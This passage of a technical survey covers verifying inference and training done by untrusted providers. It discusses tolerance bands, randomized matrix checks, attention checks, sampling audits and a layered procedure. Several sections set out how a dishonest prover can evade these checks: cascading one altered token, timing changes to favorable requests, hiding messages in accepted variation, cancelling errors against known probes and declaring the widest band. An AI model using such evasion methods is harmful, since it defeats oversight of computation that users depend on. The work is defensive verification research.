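For ordinary models, *TAO* sets a separate security goal that accepted deviations shouldn't combine into a large error in the final answer. Honest differences stay about the same size through the network, but this is weak evidence that the goal is met, because deliberate errors need not cancel as honest ones do. The failed attacks are better evidence, at least for FP32. In the BF16 tests by Shi and colleagues, tampering did grow through the network. Activation-DiFR rejected about 99% or more of the tampered runs when it compared the final activations, but it never rejected the output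 of the part where the tampering took place. Comparing final activations can therefore catch a change that a local comparison accepts, though it may not identify who made it.

One changed token can also alter all the later ones, which *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) calls a cascade. Cooper and colleagues point out that if each token has an independent chance *p* of changing, the chance of at least one change in *L* tokens is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*. If *p* is 0.1%, a 1,000-token reply has a 63% chance of containing at least one change.

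A dishonest prover needs only one such opportunity. After changing one token, the prover can run the model honestly on the new text. A verifier who feeds in the prover's tokens will find that the rest of the reply matches, so the harm can grow without using any more of the band.

A prover can also wait for favorable requests. If the band allows a decisive token to be changed in one request in 10,000, a prover handling a million requests a day has about 100 opportunities a day, even though the average request is safe. In training, accepted changes stay in the weights, so Ge and colleagues limit changes over the whole run as well as at each step.

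Accepted variation can also serve as a hidden communication channel, because a prover who may return any of several results can convey information by choosing among them. Cankaya raises this risk for approximate checks.

### How to report slack

A figure for slack is hard to interpret without the conditions that produced it. A useful report gives:

1. what the adversary knew and could change;
2. the accepted region, including the distance, τ, the number format and the points in the computation where the check applies;
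3. the largest harmful effect that the tests achieved inside that region;
4. the false-rejection rate at the same τ;
5. whether the effect is a proved upper limit or only the result of the strongest attack tried.

The adversary's knowledge affects how much a result proves. The simulated adversary of Shi and colleagues didn't know the thresholds or see the original prompt, so its success means a better-informed adversary could do at least as much harm. A failed attack is more informative if the adversary knew everything, as in *TAO*.

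Reports should state the accepted region, because a detection rate can leave it out. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* explicitly treats any change inside its calibrated error budget as floating-point noise rather than a detectable attack.

Success rates also don't show how close failed attacks came. On Qwen3-8B, attacks within the probabilistic bound in *TAO* rarely succeeded, but the failed ones closed 33 to 40% of the gap to their target on average, compared with about 4% under the measured thresholds. A small improvement in the attack would matter much more under the probabilistic bound.

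The false-rejection rate has to be measured at the same threshold as the detection rate, since a check can catch every attack by rejecting everything. In tests by Shi and colleagues, the SENTINEL check rejected 96% of tampered runs on Qwen3.8-27B, but also 88% of honest ones. They adapted it from a training method, so the original may work better for training. Lim and Yong similarly write that a tolerance for comparing ordinary inference with an integer model would need matched tests on honest and adversarial runs.

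Most published figures for slack come from testing particular attacks. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), for example, sets its thresholds from the smallest separation it observes between an honest model and a set of adversarial ones. Testing another adversarial model could lower that minimum but not raise it, so the figure describes only the models tested.

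*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) instead proves a limit on the final error. Its protocol uses two thresholds, Δ₀ and a larger Δ. The protocol always accepts an honest prover whose output is within Δ₀ of the exact answer. If the output is more than Δ away, it rejects any prover, however powerful, except with a small probability ε that the verifier chooses in advance. It guarantees nothing when the error is between Δ₀ and Δ.

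The protocol works from the output back to the input, turning a claim about each layer into a claim about the one before it, until the verifier checks the input directly. Das and colleagues set the tolerance for each step so that an output error above Δ almost certainly leaves a detectable error at every later step, including the final check. Small deviations therefore can't accumulate into a large accepted error.

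The proof of this guarantee requires extra bits of arithmetic precision, and their number grows roughly in proportion to the depth of the computation, so a deep network would probably need far more precision than FP32 offers. The result also applies only to circuits built from additions and multiplications, so a language model's other functions would first have to be approximated with those operations.

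| | Adversary | Accepted region | Largest effect | False rejections | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TAO*, measured thresholds | Knows the model, input and thresholds | Error profile at each operator, FP32 | No answer changed | 0 of 1,000 | Strongest attack tried |
| Shi and colleagues, tests of TOPLOC | Knows the model but not the thresholds | TOPLOC's limits on the largest activations, BF16 | Early stops accepted in 52%, 100% and 0% of runs on three models | None observed | Strongest attack tried |
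| Jin and colleagues, activations | Knows the model and the check | Length of the difference at block boundaries, BF16 | Predictions changed within the range of honest error | Not given | Strongest attack tried |
| Das and colleagues | Unlimited computing power | Final output within Δ of the exact answer | Error of at most Δ, except with probability ε | None within Δ₀ | Proved |

Even a proved limit applies only to the computation in the proof. Szász and colleagues showed that a bound on a network's full-precision output need not hold for the floating-point program that people run. Anyone reporting a proved limit should therefore specify whether it covers the full-precision network or the floating-point program. They should also explain what the limit means for the model's decisions, because an output error of Δ can reverse a decision whose margin is smaller than Δ.

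## Narrowing the band without rejecting honest runs

A verifier can narrow the band without rejecting more honest runs by permitting fewer configurations, computing its own reference in higher precision, or using a statistic that separates rounding from tampering more clearly. It can also make the band harder to exploit, without narrowing it, by making the check unpredictable and combining evidence over many checks.

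### Permitting fewer configurations

A specification often permits more implementations than its writer intended. In *Kernel Contracts*, Veit (2026) gives the example that a kernel described as supporting FP8 may add in 16-bit or 32-bit precision, or silently switch to BF16 for awkward matrix shapes. Honest versions can differ by around 1%, so a band that accepts them all must be at least that wide. Veit proposes a written contract for each kernel that states the input format, the precision of the running total, the reference computation and the tolerance.

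The number format can affect the width of the band more than the GPU does. In *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, Alpay and Başaran (2026) measured the honest error in large matrix products, relative to the size of the output. On their main GPU it was about 0.0002 in FP16, 0.0015 in BF16 and 0.0016 in FP8. On two other Nvidia cards of the same generation, the errors were at most 26% larger. Excluding FP8 and BF16 would make the band about eight times narrower, while excluding one of the cards would narrow it much less.

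Narrowing the band means the provider can no longer use the cheapest format or whatever hardware is available. Tampering that fits inside the narrower band still passes.

### Computing the reference in higher precision

When the prover and verifier both compute in BF16 on different hardware, the difference between their results includes rounding errors from both. If those errors are independent and equally large, having the verifier use a higher-precision reference with almost no error reduces the typical difference by a factor of √2, or about 30%. One reference can also serve several kinds of hardware. Veit compared FP32 matrix products from an AMD MI300X and an Nvidia H100 with an FP64 reference and found nearly identical errors. But if the verifier has the same setup as the prover, their rounding errors are identical and cancel, so a higher-precision reference would widen the band.

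*IMMACULATE* compares a run with an FP32 reference computed in a protected area of a CPU. For each token, it measures the distance between the two sets of next-token probabilities as half the sum of their absolute differences. With Llama-3-70B, this distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of tokens in honest BF16 runs, 1.7% in FP8 runs, and 11% when an 8-billion-parameter model replaced the 70B model.

The reference run took 400 to 900 times as long as ordinary inference on the four models tested, so a verifier can use it only for a small sample. With thresholds strict enough to protect honest providers, the check also flagged only 1.3 to 10.3% of FP8 requests, depending on the model and the type of question.

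A better reference can't remove the prover's rounding, including the last step, when the GPU rounds an FP32 total to a 16-bit format. *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) found that checking the total before this last rounding can reveal errors about 1,000 times smaller. This check requires a modified kernel and is less useful to a remote verifier, who would have to receive the unrounded numbers or trust the kernel on the prover's machine.

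### Using a better statistic

Gao and colleagues also set tighter thresholds for checksums, which compare the sum of each row of a matrix product with the same sum calculated from the inputs. They use the mean, largest and smallest entries of each row of the inputs to estimate how much rounding should make the two sums differ. Their thresholds were 7 to 20 times the actual rounding error in FP32 and FP64, and 48 to 158 times in BF16, with no false alarms in their tests. An earlier probabilistic method gave thresholds 160 to 4,200 times the actual error. Gao and colleagues' checks slowed matrix multiplication by an average of 12% on Huawei's Ascend chips.

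Gao and colleagues designed the method for random hardware faults. A row's sum doesn't change if one entry rises and another falls by the same amount, so a deliberate change of this kind passes however tight the threshold is. A verifier can prevent this by giving the entries random weights before adding them up.

### Checking a matrix product with a random vector

Freivalds' algorithm, introduced earlier for exact arithmetic, supplies such weights. For a claimed product *C* = *AB*, it compares *A*(*Bx*) with *Cx*, where *x* is a random vector called a probe. Ji, Mascagni and Li (2017), in *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*, give a small example of a fault that checksums miss. With semicolons separating the rows, the matrices are

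*A* = [2 3; 3 4], *B* = [1 −6; 1 6], *C* = [5 6; 7 6].

If *x* = (1, 2), then *Bx* = (−11, 13), and both *A*(*Bx*) and *Cx* equal (17, 19). If a fault swaps the two columns of *C*, *Cx* becomes (16, 20) and the check fails. With *x* = (1, 1), *Cx* would contain only the row sums of *C*, which the swap leaves unchanged, so the check would pass.

Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices in the standard way takes about *n*³ multiplications, and the check takes about 3*n*². For *n* = 4,096, that is about 1,400 times fewer. The time saved is smaller because GPUs handle thin matrices less efficiently. On an H100 in FP32, Veit found that checking with ten probes took 185% as long as the matrix multiplication at *n* = 1,024, 8.1% at 4,096 and 0.48% at 32,768.

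*Maverick* (2026) notes that the check saves no computation when *B* is a single vector, as it usually is when a server generates one token for one request. The verifier also needs the matrices themselves because, as Lim and Yong point out, it can't calculate *A*(*Bx*) from a commitment to secret weights.

### Whether 2⁻ᵏ survives a tolerance

In exact arithmetic, a probe made of random zeros and ones misses a wrong product with probability at most 1/2, so *k* independent probes all miss it with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. In floating-point arithmetic, even a correct product gives a small difference, so the verifier has to accept differences up to some ε, and the guarantee fails for small errors. If one entry of *C* is wrong by less than ε, each probe multiplies that error by 0 or 1, so the difference never exceeds ε and the product passes however many probes the verifier uses.

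Ji and colleagues instead draw the entries of *x* from a normal distribution. They prove that a wrong product passes one probe with probability at most

2Φ(ε/σ) − 1,

where σ is the length of the error in the worst row of *C*. For *k* probes, this is raised to the power *k*. The table applies the formula to a single wrong entry:

| Size of the error | Missed by one probe | Missed by eight probes |
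|---|---|---|
| 0.25ε | 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 0.5ε | 95% | 69% |
| ε | 68% | 4.7% |
| 1.5ε | 50% | 0.4% |
| 2ε | 38% | 0.05% |
| 10ε | 8% | 2 in a billion |

The textbook figure of 0.4% for eight probes holds only for errors of at least about 1.5ε. Smaller errors are harder to catch than this, and larger ones are easier.

Veit's measurements show a similar pattern. The check never detected a single wrong entry at half its threshold, even though the textbook chance of a miss with 20 probes is about one in a million. It detected 60 to 82% of errors at the threshold, depending on the GPU, and all errors at 1.5 times the threshold or more.

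Alpay and Başaran state that a product that passes their check is within τ of *AB* with confidence 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. Freivalds' theorem doesn't imply this, because it limits the chance that the difference is exactly zero, not the chance that it falls below τ. In the table, an error equal to the tolerance goes undetected by eight probes about twelve times as often as 2⁻ᵏ implies.

### A calibrated check on real GPUs

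Alpay and Başaran published their check in June 2026. They divide the largest entry of *A*(*BX*) − *CX* by the largest entry of *CX*, where the columns of *X* are the probes, and call the result the residual. They set τ to three times the largest residual from honest runs, which gave 0.000606 for FP16. They then tried the check with eight probes on a less precise product and on a corrupted one:

| Product | Residual | Result with the FP16 band |
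|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 0.00158 | Flagged |
| The same product, recomputed with FP32 addition | 0.00027 | Accepted |
| FP16 | 0.00031 | Accepted |
| The same product with one bit flipped | 0.00201 | Rejected |
| The same product, recomputed | 0.00031 | Accepted |

The FP8 product came from an honest but less precise run, and the check correctly showed that it didn't meet the FP16 standard. The bit flip is a single example, and a flip in one of the last digits would have changed the number much less. By a rough calculation, one entry in a 4,096 × 4,096 product of random matrices could be wrong by 10% of a typical entry's size and still pass eight probes about 40% of the time, because the check compares the error with sums over whole rows.

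Alpay and Başaran estimate that, on an H200 NVL, corruption of up to 0.1% of the output in FP16 and 0.5% in FP8 can pass the check. They didn't test how changes of that size could affect a model's answers. Shi and colleagues made models stop early with changes of 0.4 to 0.9% of the activations' length, so a 0.5% window isn't obviously harmless.

Veit objects to any tolerance copied from the measured error of the implementation under test, because such a tolerance contains no independent information about what is correct. A band calibrated on the faulty GPU it is meant to check would be wide. Measuring on trusted machines, as described earlier, avoids the most serious form of this problem.

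### Probes that the prover can't predict

The figures so far assume that the prover doesn't know the probe. Alpay and Başaran's records include the random seed behind each probe so anyone can repeat the check later. But a prover who knows *x* in advance can choose errors of any size that cancel for that *x*, as the column swap did for (1, 1). In one test, a product that was wrong by 50% of its length had a residual of 0.00024 and passed. Comparing several machines didn't help when all of them were corrupted in the same way, because the four copies agreed with each other and all passed.

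The solution is to derive the probe from a hash of the claimed output. The prover then has to commit to an output before learning the probe, and changing the output changes the probe unpredictably. With this probe, the residual of the half-wrong product rose to 0.636, and the check rejected all four copies. Anyone can still repeat the check, because the output determines the probe.

A prover could still try many slightly different outputs until one draws probes that miss the error. Using more probes makes this impractical. An error of 2ε escapes eight normal probes about once in 2,200 draws, which a prover could feasibly try, but it escapes forty less than once in ten quadrillion. The verifier can also add a random number of its own after the prover has committed to an output, or keep the probes secret, as one of the two attention checks below does.

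### Two checks for attention

Attention consists of two matrix products, with a softmax in between that turns the scores from the first into weights for the second. Random probes can check the two products but not the softmax's exponentials, because those aren't linear.

Alpay and Başaran recompute the scores and probabilities in FP32, check that each row of probabilities adds up to one, and compare the final output with the claimed one. Honest runs had a residual of 0.002, and a hardware fault raised it to 0.22. Because the fault recurred identically on every run, repeating the run on the same hardware would have shown no difference. They tested the check only at a small size, and it repeats much of the work.

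*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*, also from June 2026, avoids most of the recomputation. The GPU returns the exponential of each score, and a protected area of the CPU raises each exponential to a secret whole-number power and multiplies the results. The logarithm of this product should equal the sum of the scores, each multiplied by its power. For scores of 1 and 2 with powers of 3 and 2, that sum is 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7. If the GPU returns 7.5 for the second exponential instead of 7.39, the logarithm is 7.03. A dishonest GPU could hide this by changing the first exponential too, but it would have to guess the powers. Secret normal probes then check the weighted sums.

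These checks were 11 to 20 times as fast as recomputation. They still take little compute when the model generates one token at a time, because the CPU keeps the probe's product with earlier tokens and adds only the new token's.

Each check caught all 1,000 injected faults, but the faults were easy to catch. Each fault changed a randomly chosen number by 1% of its size or by 0.01, whichever was larger. Many exponentials are far smaller than 0.01, so adding 0.01 to one changes its logarithm enormously. Neither paper tested an adversary who tailored changes to stay within the attention check's tolerance, so the results better support using these checks against faults and crude substitution than against careful tampering.

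### Sampling outputs

The sampling formula given earlier shows how a band weakens random checks. If a prover has altered 1% of its outputs and the check detects every altered output it samples, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If nine tenths of the altered outputs fall inside the band, that chance drops to 26%, and if all of them do, it drops to zero.

*TensorCommitments* (2026) proves a similar bound for sampling within a model. If the verifier checks a layer with probability *p*, and a share ρ of the layer's numbers is wrong by more than the tolerance, *k* samples detect this with probability at least *p*(1 − (1 − ρ)^*k*). With *p* at 10%, ρ at 1% and 300 samples, the bound is only 9.5%, because the verifier usually doesn't check the layer.

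As with sampled proofs, the draw must come after the prover has committed to its results. *VeriLLM* makes the draw with a verifiable random function. Predicting the function's output requires a secret key, but anyone can check it afterwards. VeriLLM's operators also can't tell test requests from real ones.

*IMMACULATE* audits about 3,000 requests a day. Since false alarms accumulate over that many checks, it rejects a provider only if four or more fail in a day. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the check catches 1% of those, an average of three audits fail each day. Four or more fail on about 35% of days, so the provider is very unlikely to go a month without being rejected.

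This rule depends on an extremely low false-rejection rate. The paper tested only a few thousand requests, which could rule out only rates above roughly 0.1% even if none failed. It therefore estimates the rate, at below one in 100,000, by fitting a curve to the rarest honest results. If the rate were actually 0.1%, an honest provider would also average three failures a day and be rejected as often as the cheat, so a verifier should investigate failures before penalizing anyone.

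### A layered procedure

A verifier can combine these remedies so that most honest results pass a strict check and only disputed ones need a check that takes much more compute. The prover first registers the configurations it will use, and the verifier calibrates a separate band for each. With every result, the prover commits to the output, the configuration and the settings needed to repeat the run. The verifier draws the sample only after the prover has made these commitments.

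1. **Exact match.** If the verifier has the right hardware or can simulate it, it repeats the run and compares hashes. A match passes. A mismatch goes straight to the third step, because a band would forgive the small changes that the exact match has just exposed.
2. **Narrow band.** If the verifier can't reproduce the bits, it compares the results using the band for the declared configuration. Random probes make this cheaper for large matrix products.
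3. **Higher-precision recomputation.** For a mismatch or a result outside the band, the two sides find the first operation on which they disagree, as in *TAO*. The verifier recomputes that operation in FP32 or FP64 from inputs that both accept. A result beyond a second limit, also set in advance, fails. One within the limit counts as ambiguous.

Ambiguous results should count towards a limit for the whole run, as in the scheme by Ge and colleagues, so that a prover can't produce them indefinitely. The verifier should also continue from the recomputed numbers instead of the prover's. A dishonest prover then gains nothing from a deviation that reaches the third step.

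The prover still has a reason to declare whichever configuration has the widest band, and the product with the flipped bit shows what is at stake. Its residual of 0.00201 was more than three times the FP16 limit, but three times the honest FP8 residual is about 0.005, so it would have passed as FP8. Some rules can prevent this:

- The prover can't change its declaration after committing to a result, and a result that fails its own band can't pass under another.
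- The verifier tests declarations by repeating some runs exactly on the declared hardware.
- The agreement excludes kernels whose results can't be repeated, unless the prover has a good reason to use them. Otherwise, a prover could choose one to avoid the exact match.
- The prover can't choose the configuration request by request. A provider that runs 5% of its traffic in FP8 could otherwise save the wider band for the one request that approves a payment. The customer's price plan or a fixed schedule could determine the configuration instead.
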